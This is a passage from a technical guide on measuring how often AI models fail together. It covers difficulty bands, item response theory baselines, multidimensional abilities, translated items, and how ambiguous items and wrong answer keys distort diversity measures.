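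If there is no separate pool, the other models in the test can grade the items for each pair. This requires no extra runs, but each pair gets its own difficulty bands, and a test with few models gives crude grades. With four models, as in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, leaving out one allows only four possible grades, and leaving out a pair would allow only three. A close relative of a model under test can also reintroduce that model's errors into the grading, so it is safer to leave out relatives too.

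Excluding the models under test may change difficulty estimates little when the pool is large. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found that leaving out any one developer's models hardly changed estimates from a pool of 122 models. But in the nine-model pool of *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), removing one model shifted fitted difficulties 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as sampling noise would.

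Evaluators often check their grades by removing one model at a time and correlating the new grades with the old. This is a weak test, because both sets of grades come from mostly the same models. If 17 models failed equally difficult items independently, the grades would be pure noise, yet the average of all 17 would still have a correlation of about 0.97 with the average of 16. The lowest correlation Lin and colleagues found by removing one model was 0.983, which is only slightly higher. Grading the items with two separate halves of the pool is a stricter test, since noise would then give a correlation of about zero. Lin and colleagues did this with 200 random splits, and the average correlation was 0.82.

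It is also a mistake to choose the grades that best predict the failures of the models under test, because this favours grades calculated from the same answers. Park and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement between models on a problem explained 77–79% of the variation in their average accuracy. They rejected disagreement as a measure of difficulty, calling it "structurally circular", because it came from the same answers as the accuracy. The figure fell to 47–60% when they calculated disagreement from runs with the opposite reasoning setting.

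### When people and models find different items hard

Models may fail on items that people find easy. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, asked 45 vision models to recognise objects from silhouettes. Of these, 34 were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of those 34 matched the error consistency between observers. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that level, so the items that models and people got wrong still overlapped considerably.

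Park and colleagues found differences on both the easier and the hardest problems, as measured by human error rates. On 204 problems that fewer than 60% of examinees missed, extended reasoning caused one model to fail 11 that it had otherwise solved. The hardest group had 23 problems, each missed by at least 93% of examinees. A larger model with extended reasoning solved six of these and a smaller one solved nine, with four in common. Seven problems were solved by only one model, and 12 by neither. If the models had failed independently, both would have failed on about ten, so the overlap was close to chance, though 23 problems are too few to be sure. This is still the right kind of count because the problems were chosen without using either model.

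Human disagreement is a poor substitute for a human pass rate. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of models that mark short answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on an item and how well models agreed with the markers. Markers may disagree because the marking rules are vague, while a model may struggle with a child's spelling.

Model-based difficulty grades are better for finding out whether two models share more failures than other models' results would suggest, while human grades are better for finding out whether a human reviewer would notice those failures. If an item is easy for people but hard for models, a reviewer who checks the answer will probably catch the mistake, but may not bother to check. If the item is hard for people too, the reviewer may miss the mistake even after checking. When both kinds of grade are available, counting joint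 failures for each combination of human and model difficulty is more useful than averaging the two grades.

### How the mix of items sets the score

A test's mix of easy and hard items can largely determine how similar the models tested on it appear. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) showed this with image classifiers in *Trivial or Impossible*. They trained 13 variants of one network, changing features such as the architecture, training method or data order, and tested them on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection. Error consistency was about 0.7 whatever they changed, and changing the architecture affected it no more than random hardware variation did.

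All 13 networks were right on 48.2% of the images and all were wrong on 14.3%. Their average accuracy was 69%, so if their errors had been independent and the images equally difficult, all 13 would have been right on fewer than 1%. Meding and colleagues then compared 11 very different networks, including a heavily compressed one and one trained on both images and text. At least 10 of the 11 were right on 46.0% of the images, which the paper calls "trivial", and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%, which it calls "impossible". Only the remaining 42.5% could be of much use for telling the networks apart.

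The calculation below shows how strongly such a mix can affect the scores. Suppose two models are always right on trivial items, always wrong on impossible ones, and each have an independent 50% chance of being right on every item in between. Only the test changes from row to row.

| Trivial | Impossible | In between | Correctness disagreement | Joint failure | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
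| 46% | 11.5% | 42.5% | 21% | 22% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.47 |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 22.5% | 0.87 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0 |

With the ImageNet mix, error consistency is 0.52 even though the models' errors are independent on every item that either could get right or wrong. Replacing most of the trivial and impossible items with items of intermediate difficulty would make the same two models look more diverse.

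When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, error consistency fell sharply, in many cases towards zero. They concluded that the difficulty of the images had hidden real differences between the networks. However, they had chosen which images to remove using results from the same networks they were comparing. If the networks had all learned the same bias, nearly all of them would have failed the same images, and discarding those images would have removed the evidence of the bias. Meding and colleagues correctly point out that two networks could still agree on the remaining images, but this does not show whether the overlap on the removed images came from the images or from shared biases. Selecting the images for each pair using results from the other nine networks would be a fairer test, though a bias common to all 11 would still look like difficulty.

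Experiments with people provide better evidence that the images themselves mattered. Volunteers saw pairs of images, one trivial and one impossible, and guessed which was easier for a network. They were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In another experiment, the networks' average accuracy was 61% on images that people considered normally presented and 34% on those they considered very oddly presented. Label errors explained only a small part of the impossible group.

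Removing the extremes is reasonable for studying how networks differ, but bad for measuring protection against joint failure. A second network would not have helped on the impossible images, so removing them takes out many of the joint failures that the evaluator needs to count. In the 100-item example with models A and B, keeping only the 20 items on which exactly one was right would give 100% correctness disagreement, an error consistency of −1 and no joint failures.

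Some benchmarks deliberately choose items that split models. *DISCO* (2025) shortens large tests by keeping the items on which a group of reference models disagree most, because those are the most informative for ranking models. A separate program then predicts each model's full-test score from its answers. This saves computing time, but disagreement on the shortened test will usually be higher than on the full one. Diversity is therefore better measured on the original items, or at least on a random sample of them.

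Other filters distort the result in the opposite direction. If the designers keep only questions that several strong models failed, those models and closely related ones will appear to fail together more often than they do in ordinary use. An evaluator therefore needs to know which questions the designers discarded and which models' results they used to choose them.

### Choosing bands and comparing groups

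Three bands are a reasonable starting point for most tests. The number of joint failures in the hard band usually limits how many bands are practical. If two models both fail on 10 of the 100 items in that band, the 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate runs from about 5% to 17%. With 40 joint failures among 400 items, it runs from about 7% to 13%. Kordi and colleagues could use ten equal bands on a test like MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. On a test with 300 items, ten bands would leave 30 items in each.

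When a band is too wide, difficulty varies a lot within it, and this variation adds joint failures of the kind that Eckhardt and Lee described. Narrower bands reduce this effect, so a band is worth splitting whenever both parts would still have enough items.

Bands of equal size guarantee enough items in each, but "hard" then only means hard compared with the rest of that test. Fixed cut-offs have a clearer meaning. Park and colleagues, for example, call a problem hard if more than three-quarters of examinees missed it, which leaves 78 hard problems out of 339. Evaluators should choose the cut-offs before they see any joint failures, then check whether other reasonable choices change the result. The grading method can also matter. In *FinExam-10K*, three ways of weighting the same 17 models produced hard bands ranging from 1,347 to 1,727 questions.

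Difficulty bands also help an evaluator compare joint failure between subjects, languages or types of task. Suppose two models fail together on 2% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, in both law and medicine. If 20% of the law items and 80% of the medical items are hard, the joint failure rates are 5.6% in law and 16.4% in medicine. The models look far less safe in medicine, although their results at each level of difficulty are identical. Comparing the subjects band by band, or giving each band the same weight in both subjects, removes the difference.

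*HyperBrowseComp* (2026) tests web-browsing agents in 13 languages. The five models it compared all failed the same 244 of its 423 questions, and the share of questions that all five failed differed between languages. But each language has its own set of questions, so a higher share may simply mean that its questions are harder. Grading the questions' difficulty without using those models would help to check this.

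*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* had a similar problem comparing English questions with questions in four Indian languages. Models were right on 62% of the English questions and 48% of the others. The study measured how often a model abandoned a right answer after the prompt suggested a wrong one, and compared the languages within difficulty bands set by the other three models. The rate was still higher in the Indian languages, by 9.5 percentage points on easy questions and 17.1 on hard ones. The 95% interval for the rate on hard English questions ran from 13.9% to 41.7%, so the size of the gap on hard questions is uncertain.

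Matching questions by difficulty can also remove most of a difference. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions in several languages and compared the reasoning they wrote. When a model gave the same answer in two languages, its reasoning was less alike if the answer was wrong. The contrast was 0.293, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that the reasoning was more alike for every pair of right answers than for any pair of wrong ones. When they matched questions by how many of seven languages they were answered correctly in, the contrast fell to 0.073, with a confidence interval that included zero. Most of the original contrast therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of the questions.

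However, that match was not fully independent of the result, because the seven languages included the two being compared. If those two shared a wrong answer, at most five of the seven answers could be right, and if both were right, at least two were. Counting only the other five languages would have avoided this.

Matched rates help explain a difference between groups, but they don't replace the unmatched rates. If the medical questions people ask really are harder than the legal ones, users of the medical system face a 16.4% joint failure rate, even though the models are no worse at medicine than at law.

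## Using item response theory to see where disagreement should fall

Counting joint failures in each difficulty band shows where two models fail together, but not whether they do so more often than two unrelated models would on equally hard items. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, provides that comparison. It puts models and items on a single scale and predicts each model's chance of answering each item correctly. An evaluator can use two models' chances to work out how often exactly one would be right, and how often both would be wrong, if the models were unrelated.

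### The one-, two- and three-parameter formulas

The simplest version gives each model one number, its ability θ, and each item one number, its difficulty b. The chance of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model's chance of answering an item correctly depends only on the gap between its ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when the difficulty is one unit below the ability, 88% at two units below and 95% at three. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes none of these predictions, so the evaluator has to fix the zero point, for instance by setting the average ability to zero.

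The two-parameter formula adds discrimination, a, which controls how steeply the chance rises with ability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If a model's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 88% when the item's discrimination, a, is 2, but only 62% when a is 0.5. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted this formula separately to each subject in MMLU, a 57-subject multiple-choice test. Average discrimination was about twelve times as high in high school government and politics as in high school mathematics, though each subject had its own ability scale. In mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a discrimination of zero, so a model's overall ability did not predict whether it would get them right.

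The third parameter is a guessing floor, c, the chance that a model gets the item right without any relevant ability:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

For random guessing among four options, c is 0.25. An item's difficulty is then the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%.

Extra parameters bring modest gains. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, tested the formulas on answers left out of the fit, using 189 models and 31,554 multiple-choice items. The one-parameter version correctly predicted whether an answer was right 80.9% of the time, the two-parameter version 81.6% and the three-parameter version 82.3%. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) found no consistent improvement from adding parameters. Fei and colleagues also note that guessing floors are usually hard to estimate. The floor can instead be fixed at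 one divided by the number of options, as Ali (2026) did in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*.

### Fitting the formulas to a table of results

The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fitting means finding the abilities and item parameters that make this table most probable. For any set of values, the probability of the table is the product of the probabilities of its cells, which are p for each right answer and 1 − p for each wrong one. Multiplying them assumes that, once ability and difficulty are fixed, one model's success on an item doesn't help predict another's. Psychometricians call this local independence.

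Takayama and Shimizu fit the values in alternating steps. They hold the item parameters fixed and find the best ability for each model, then hold the abilities fixed and find the best parameters for each item. After resetting the scale, they repeat both steps until the values stop changing. The procedure can stop at values that are not the best overall, so it is worth running from several starting points.

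If every model fails an item, the item has no best-fitting difficulty, because raising the difficulty always makes the observed results more probable. The fit can show that the item is too hard for these models, but not by how much. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) includes proof tasks that no model had solved at publication. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar problem with discrimination, which grows without limit if an item happens to separate the stronger models perfectly from the weaker ones. Evaluators usually add a penalty that pulls extreme values towards the middle, so the estimated difficulty of an item that every model fails depends on the penalty as well as the data.

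Researchers disagree about how to fit an item response model. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) rejects estimating abilities and item parameters jointly, because each added AI model brings another unknown ability, which can leave the item estimates biased however many models there are. It averages over a distribution of abilities instead. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) warns that the classical form of this averaging may not suit data with few models and very many items. The bias in joint estimation matters less on a benchmark with thousands of items, because it is mainly a problem for short tests, where each ability is estimated from a few answers.

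More models improve the item estimates, and more items improve the ability estimates. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item parameters fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. For the one-parameter formula, a rough calculation gives a standard error for an item's difficulty of at best 2 / √N, where N is the number of models. With 25 models, an estimated 50% chance of a correct answer is compatible with a true chance of about 31% to 69%. With 100 models, the range is about 40% to 60%. The error is larger for items far beyond the models' ability. If an item's difficulty is three units above every model's ability, 100 models give a standard error of 0.47 instead of 0.2.

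About 100 models can be enough for usable estimates. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used 102 models on one test and 103 on another, and the item parameters agreed strongly when they fitted two halves of the pool separately. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* estimated difficulties from two groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. Those thousand models represented only 50 combinations of base family and size, so the pool had far fewer than a thousand independent test-takers. As Takayama and Shimizu point out, running the same model again doesn't add a test-taker either, though it can reduce noise.

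Knowing the probability that each model assigns to the correct option can partly make up for a shortage of models. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 models with only right-or-wrong results. Adding 50 models with known probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 more with right-or-wrong results. They assumed that both kinds of data measure the same thing, which may not be true if the two kinds come from different test procedures.

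### Disagreement and joint failure at each difficulty

Suppose that two equally able models each have a chance p of getting an item right, and that they err independently given its difficulty. With 1 − p as the chance of failure, Eckhardt and Lee's rates for a single input become

correctness disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

joint failure = (1 − p)².

The table below gives both rates with a discrimination of 1, first without guessing and then with a floor of 0.25.

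| Item difficulty compared with ability | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Exactly one right, with guessing | Both wrong, with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below | 9% | 0.2% | 7% | 0.1% |
| 1 below | 39% | 7% | 32% | 4% |
| Equal | 50% | 25% | 47% | 14% |
| 1 above | 39% | 53% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 above | 9% | 91% | 41% | 51% |
| Far above | 0% | 100% | 37.5% | 56% |

If the models cannot get items right by guessing, they disagree on 9% of items whose difficulty is three units below their ability and on 9% of items three units above it, even though they are usually both right on the easier items and usually both wrong on the harder ones.

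The same curve complicates comparisons between generations of models. As two models that start three units below an item's difficulty improve together, their disagreement on it rises from 9% to 50% and then falls back to 9%, while the chance that both fail keeps falling. A change in disagreement therefore doesn't show by itself whether the newer pair is safer.

Higher discrimination concentrates disagreement on items whose difficulty is close to the models' ability. For items three units above that ability, the models disagree on 0.5% and both fail 99.5% if discrimination is 2, but they disagree on 30% and both fail 67% if it is 0.5.

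On the hardest items, two models guessing among four options will still disagree by luck, with one right and the other wrong, 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of the time. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, Ali asked each multiple-choice question four times, shifting the options by one letter each time, and gave credit only if all four answers were right. A model that guesses with any fixed preference among the letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of earning credit on a question.

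If the two models differ in ability, with chances p₁ and p₂ of being right, expected disagreement is p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁) and expected joint failure is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Under the one-parameter formula, the difference in ability also determines how often each model is right when they disagree. The weaker model is right in 27% of correctness disagreements when the models are one unit apart, 12% at two units and 5% at three. These shares are the same at every difficulty, so a much weaker partner will rarely correct the stronger model.

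### Comparing observed with expected disagreement

To make the comparison, an evaluator first estimates the item parameters from a reference pool that excludes the two models and their close relatives. The evaluator then keeps those parameters fixed and estimates each model's ability from its own answers. The formulas give the expected disagreement and expected joint failure for each item, and the evaluator adds these up within each difficulty band.

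Suppose a hard band has 200 items, all one unit above the ability of both models. Without guessing, each model should fail about 146 items. They should disagree, with exactly one model right, on about 79 items, and both should be wrong on about 107. In the results, each model does fail 146, but they disagree on only 50. Both are therefore wrong on (146 + 146 − 50) / 2 = 121 items, 14 more than expected. The number of disagreements would typically vary by about 7 by chance, so a shortfall of 29 is very unlikely to be luck.

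If the models disagree less than expected, they share errors for some reason besides the difficulty the formula captures. They may have learned from the same text, or one may be a modified version of the other. If they disagree more than expected, each is right more often where the other is wrong, which may reflect different skills or just different guessing habits. For example, if one model always guesses A, the other always guesses D, and the right answers are spread evenly over four options, exactly one model is right on 50% of items, instead of the 37.5% expected from independent random guesses.

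Before interpreting either result, the evaluator should check each model's accuracy in the band. If both models do worse there than the formula predicts, they will have more joint failures than expected even if their errors are independent.

Residual correlation summarises the same comparison in one number. A residual is a model's result on an item (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus its predicted chance of success. If both models have a 30% chance on an item, the product of their residuals is 0.09 when both are wrong, 0.49 when both are right and −0.21 when exactly one is right. Under independence, these products average zero. Dividing their average by the spread of the residuals gives a correlation, which is positive if the models succeed and fail together more than predicted. Like error consistency, a residual correlation calculated only for the whole test can hide differences between bands.

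Including the two models in the fit biases this correlation downwards. Estimating an item's difficulty makes the residuals on that item add up to roughly zero across the pool, which pushes the average correlation between pairs towards −1 / (m − 1), where m is the number of models. That is about −0.01 with 72 models but −0.2 with six. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which looks for dependence between grading criteria, leaves both members of a pair out of the fit and runs simulated data with no dependence through the same steps. An evaluator of models can use such a simulation to find the correlation the method produces when there is no dependence.

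Examiners have long made similar comparisons to catch candidates who copy. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014) cites methods going back to 1974, including one that uses a nominal response model, which gives every answer option its own curve. Separate curves help in judging shared wrong answers because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Fei and colleagues adapted the nominal response model to language models and found that wrong answers alone ranked the models by ability in nearly the same order as the full data (rank correlation 0.94). Equally able models may therefore favour the same wrong option without any other connection. If models that fail a question choose its three wrong options 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, two independent models will match on 54% of the questions they both get wrong, compared with 33% under CAPA's baseline.

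### How the baseline changes measured similarity

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) showed in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* how much the measured similarity of language models depends on whether the baseline accounts for question difficulty. They used published results from Stanford's HELM project for 72 models on 14,042 MMLU questions, and published results for 451 mostly open-weight models on 11,994 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

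Jo and colleagues compared four baselines: the comparison with random wrong answers from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, CAPA, and two one-ability item response formulas, one with the same difficulty for every item and one with a separate difficulty for each. To keep track of which wrong option a model chose, they treated each answer option as a separate item, which a model gets right by choosing the option if it is correct or not choosing it if it is wrong. Under the three baselines without varying difficulty, the models seemed strongly related. When difficulty could vary, the excess correlations were much smaller, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. Treating each question as a single item gave similar results.

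This suggests that models agree mainly because the same questions are easy or hard for them. But a second experiment showed that the method can also miss real similarity. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula with varying difficulty to OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared uncorrelated, even though they probably share much of their design and training. As the researchers added other companies' models to the fit, the OpenAI models began to look correlated.

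Jo and colleagues found the same pattern with 57 conventional classifiers that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, 15 were neural networks, and two were logistic regressions. The random forests looked uncorrelated when analyzed alone. Their correlation appeared as the researchers added the other classifiers and then 25 artificial ones whose chance of success did not depend on the item.

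An extreme case shows why this happens. If the pool consists of five copies of one model, every item has either five right answers or five wrong ones. The fit makes each item extremely easy or extremely hard, so it predicts every result almost perfectly and leaves almost no residuals to correlate. If we add five copies of a different model, half of the pool is right on each item where the two models differ. The fit predicts chances closer to 50% on those items, and the residuals within each set of copies move together.

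Jo and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For any pattern of joint successes and failures, some baseline makes the models look independent. One such baseline groups the items by exactly which models got them right and treats each group as a separate type. Within a type, each model gets either every item right or every item wrong, so no dependence remains. In their experiments, increasing the number of abilities from 1 to 64 also drove the unexplained correlations towards zero. A correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the evaluator can justify everything the baseline accounts for. Jo and colleagues also show that the fitted values are more stable when both the models and the items are varied.

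To investigate their conflicting results, Jo and colleagues fitted a formula with two abilities. In the HELM data, the models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. One ability may therefore describe these models well, but the pool may also be too uniform to reveal their shared weaknesses. In the other data set, the models formed two clusters that matched neither accuracy nor question type, but corresponded more closely to the models' developers and families. Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the excess similarity in that data set was real, and that a second ability should not be used to explain it away.

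They recommend choosing a varied set of models and questions, and using theory to decide which causes of agreement the baseline should account for. Evaluators should then compare several reasonable baselines and investigate any differences in the results. It also helps to estimate difficulty without the two models being compared or any models related to them, though an error that nearly every model makes will still make a question look difficult.

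Even if the baseline is right, the joint failures it explains still happen. Two models in the table have no excess correlation, yet they are wrong together on 91% of very hard items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* gives another example, using teams of answers sampled from one model. With each item's average error subtracted, the errors of two team members had a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032, about what independent sampling would produce. But they still shared the average error, which a larger team of the same kind could not remove.

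Someone deciding whether to rely on a pair of models needs to know how often both are wrong on the items they will handle, whatever the cause. The excess over the baseline is more useful for deciding how to replace one of the models. If the excess is large, another model of the same ability may share fewer failures with the first. If there is no excess, a similar model from the same pool will probably do no better, and the user needs a more able model or a different kind of check. For example, on items three units above the first model's ability, replacing a partner of equal ability with one two units more able would reduce joint failure from 91% to 70%.

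### Several kinds of ability

If one model is good at law and another at mathematics, they will have different chances on some items even if their overall ability scores are the same. A single ability score can't represent this, because it implies that models with the same score have the same chance on every item. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes the usual extension, which gives each model several abilities and each item a set of weights for them.

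A formula that ignores a second ability can predict too much or too little disagreement. Suppose a test is half law and half mathematics, all items are equally difficult, and each of two models has an 82% chance of answering correctly in its strong subject and an 18% chance in its weak one. A formula with one ability would give both models a 50% chance on every item, and so predict that they disagree on 50% of items and both fail on 25%.

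| | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from one ability | 50% | 25% |
| Models strong in different subjects | 70% | 15% |
| Models strong in the same subject | 30% | 35% |

Fitting each subject separately would make the excess and the shortfall disappear, although the models would fail together exactly as often as before.

Studies differ on how many abilities language models have. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and found that one general factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work in which Burnell and colleagues identified three factors and Ilić and Gignac found two, one of them general. These studies mostly use total benchmark scores, which can hide differences in models' strengths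 across individual items.

The number of abilities needed also varies by subject. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis of MMLU, the main pattern of correlation between items accounted for 64% of the variance in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra, where the second pattern was more than half as strong as the first. Assuming a single ability is therefore much safer for the psychology items than for the algebra items.

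### Models that do well on particular answers

Two models can also differ within a single subject or task. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They extended the one-parameter formula by placing every model and every item on a two-dimensional map. For a given general ability and item difficulty, the closer a model is to an item, the higher its predicted chance of answering correctly.

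Two of the models, versions of Phi and DeepSeek, got 3,253 and 3,239 items right. Although their totals differed by only 14, exactly one of them was right on 2,158 items, and by the counting rule both were wrong on 1,436. A single ability could not capture their different strengths. On questions about adjective order, Phi was right 92% of the time and DeepSeek 56%, but on questions about geometric shapes, Phi was right only 22% of the time and DeepSeek 56%.

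Some of the differences between models had more to do with the form of the answers than with knowledge. In one task, Web of Lies, the right answer is "Yes" on 122 items and "No" on 128. The model BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. This pair had 100% correctness disagreement and no joint failures, the best possible result on both measures. But each model was only about 50% accurate and showed no sign of being able to distinguish the two kinds of item. A user who compared their answers would see a disagreement on every item, but couldn't tell from it which model was right.

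Luo and colleagues tested whether such patterns depended on how the evaluator scores an answer. In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, they kept the prompt the same but compared the models' probabilities for the option letters instead of the full text of the options. Items with the same correct letter then grouped together more strongly on the map. Much of the grouping disappeared when they added a term to the main analysis for each model's tendency to do well on particular answers. In a smaller analysis of 100 models, though, the map still improved predictions of held-out results after they accounted for task and correct answer, so some of the remaining differences seem to reflect more than answering habits.

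Ali looked for similar patterns among 24 models on 500 MMLU questions. Apart from general ability, the largest pattern in which questions the models got right followed the letter of the correct option, not the question's content. This pattern depended heavily on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali gave credit only for questions that a model got right in all four arrangements of the options, the pattern left after accounting for general ability was marginal. Analyses done after seeing the data linked it mainly to two pairs of near-duplicates, Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. These had the two highest residual correlations of all 276 pairs, which suggests that the method can pick out closely related models. But in simulations, the test detected a second ability half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time, so it could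 have missed smaller differences in skill.

### Items whose difficulty changes in translation

Item parameters from one language may not apply in another. Dhar and colleagues fitted the formulas separately to 11 language versions of a set of mathematics problems and to seven versions of Global MMLU, using models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Difficulty was the most consistent property across languages, but it still varied a lot. On the mathematics problems, the rank correlation between difficulties in two languages averaged about 0.50, ranging from 0.19 for French and Telugu to 0.72 for German and Russian. Guessing floors were less consistent, and discrimination varied so much that estimates from one language were of little use in another.

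Some languages are harder for models overall, so Dhar and colleagues adjusted for this before comparing individual items with their English versions. On average, 48% of the mathematics problems and 32% of the Global MMLU questions still changed significantly in difficulty. In Swahili, 69% of the Global MMLU questions did. The mean shift on the mathematics problems was 1.14 units. If two equally able models each have a 50% chance on an item in English, they should both fail it 25% of the time. That rises to 57% if the translation is 1.14 units harder and falls to 6% if it is 1.14 units easier. An evaluator who used the English difficulties for a translated test could therefore mistake a change in the item for a change in how similar the models are.

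It is therefore best to estimate difficulty separately in each language. Where that isn't possible, simpler formulas are safer. Dhar and colleagues used the parameters from one language to choose half of the Global MMLU questions, then ranked models in another language on those questions. For models left out of the fit, the median rank correlation with the full test was 0.88 with the one-parameter formula and 0.73 with the three-parameter one.

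## Finding ambiguous items and wrong answer keys

Difficulty bands and item response theory both depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong, or if it lists only one of two defensible answers, the evaluator marks good answers as errors. To see the effect on a diversity score, suppose that two models never make a mistake. On ambiguous items with two defensible answers, each model picks one at random, and the key lists only one. For 100 ambiguous items and 100 items with a wrong key, we would expect these results:

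| | Both marked right | Exactly one marked right | Both marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous items | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Items with a wrong key | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Neither model has failed on anything. But the ambiguous items make the two models look diverse, while the wrong keys make them look as if they always fail together, with the same wrong answer.

### Equally accurate models that decide cases differently

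In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) study the kind of disagreement that ambiguous items produce. They use the term *predictive multiplicity* for problems where models that perform almost equally well give conflicting predictions. They start with a baseline model, normally the most accurate one, and consider every model of the same type whose error rate is at most a small margin ε higher. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if one of these models replaced the baseline. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases for which at least one of these models would change the prediction. Unlike the ambiguity of an item, this measure depends on the models being compared.

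Marx and colleagues applied both measures to predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. In one data set, a model only 1% less accurate than the best gave different predictions for more than 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the prediction for 44%. Only two predictions are possible, so when two models disagree, exactly one is right. Among every 100 people, therefore, the better model is right in about nine of the 17 disagreements and the other in about eight. Disagreement shows where many errors are, but gives almost no reason to trust one model over the other.

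Discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus ε. This follows from the counting rule for two models, since they disagree most when they never err on the same case. Hard or noisy problems, where error rates are higher, therefore leave more room for disagreement. A baseline with a 5% error rate can conflict with an equally accurate model on at most 10% of cases, while one with a 30% error rate can conflict on up to 60%.

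Much of this disagreement falls on borderline cases. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (Singh, Keane and Pakrashi, 2026) gives the example of ten equally good admissions models that split five to five on one applicant. All ten accept a second applicant whose grade average is only 0.01 higher, but her result is hardly more reliable than the first applicant's. Singh and colleagues therefore train a set of similar models and check whether they agree both on a case and on slightly altered versions of it. Withholding predictions on the most doubtful cases worked about as well as existing methods for deciding when a model should abstain. However, the resulting scores depend on the models used, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading them as properties of the data.

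A small example from Marx and colleagues shows that equally accurate models can also disagree when no case is borderline. It has 100 cases in four groups of 25, and everyone in a group has the same outcome. Four linear classifiers tie for the best possible accuracy, and each misclassifies a different one of the four groups. Any two of them disagree on 50 cases, although every case has a clear answer. They disagree because linear classifiers are too simple to fit the pattern. The disagreement is still useful, because on each case three of the four classifiers are right, so a majority vote would make no mistakes.

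Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, roughly measure how much errors concentrate on disputed items. They tested a small model that sorts messages, for instance by choosing which department should handle a support ticket. One language model had written the 1,065 test items and their answers, and a second, from another family, disputed 3.5% of those answers. The tested model was wrong on 39.9% of the disputed items and 12.2% of the others, but there were so few disputed items that they accounted for only about a tenth of its errors. No person labelled any of the items, so the two language models may have shared mistakes that went unnoticed.

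Disagreement on an ambiguous item is useful if it is reported to someone who can resolve the ambiguity, for instance by asking the other party to a contract which date was meant. Marx and colleagues suggest that when equally good models conflict about whether a person will reoffend, the authorities may want to ignore the predictions for that person. Evaluators should therefore count disagreement on ambiguous items separately from correctness disagreement, and say how those items are handled when the models are in use.

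Agreement between models doesn't show that an item is clear. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) points out that all the models may read an ambiguous question the same way the answer key does. The evaluator would then see every answer marked correct and have no reason to look further.

### Why wrong keys look like shared failures on hard items

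Suppose that a test has 1,000 items, 30 of them with a wrong key. Every model has a 90% chance of answering each item correctly, and the models fail independently. If we ignore the rare case where a model happens to make the same mistake as the key, the evaluator would record these results:

| Models in the pool | Items that every model really fails | Items on which every model is marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
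| 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 1 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 30 |

With two models, three-quarters of the recorded joint failures are false, and error consistency rises from 0 to 0.21. With five models, nearly all the joint failures are false. Real models fail together more often than in this example, so more of their all-wrong items will be genuine. Even so, adding good models to a pool removes genuine all-wrong items much faster than false ones.

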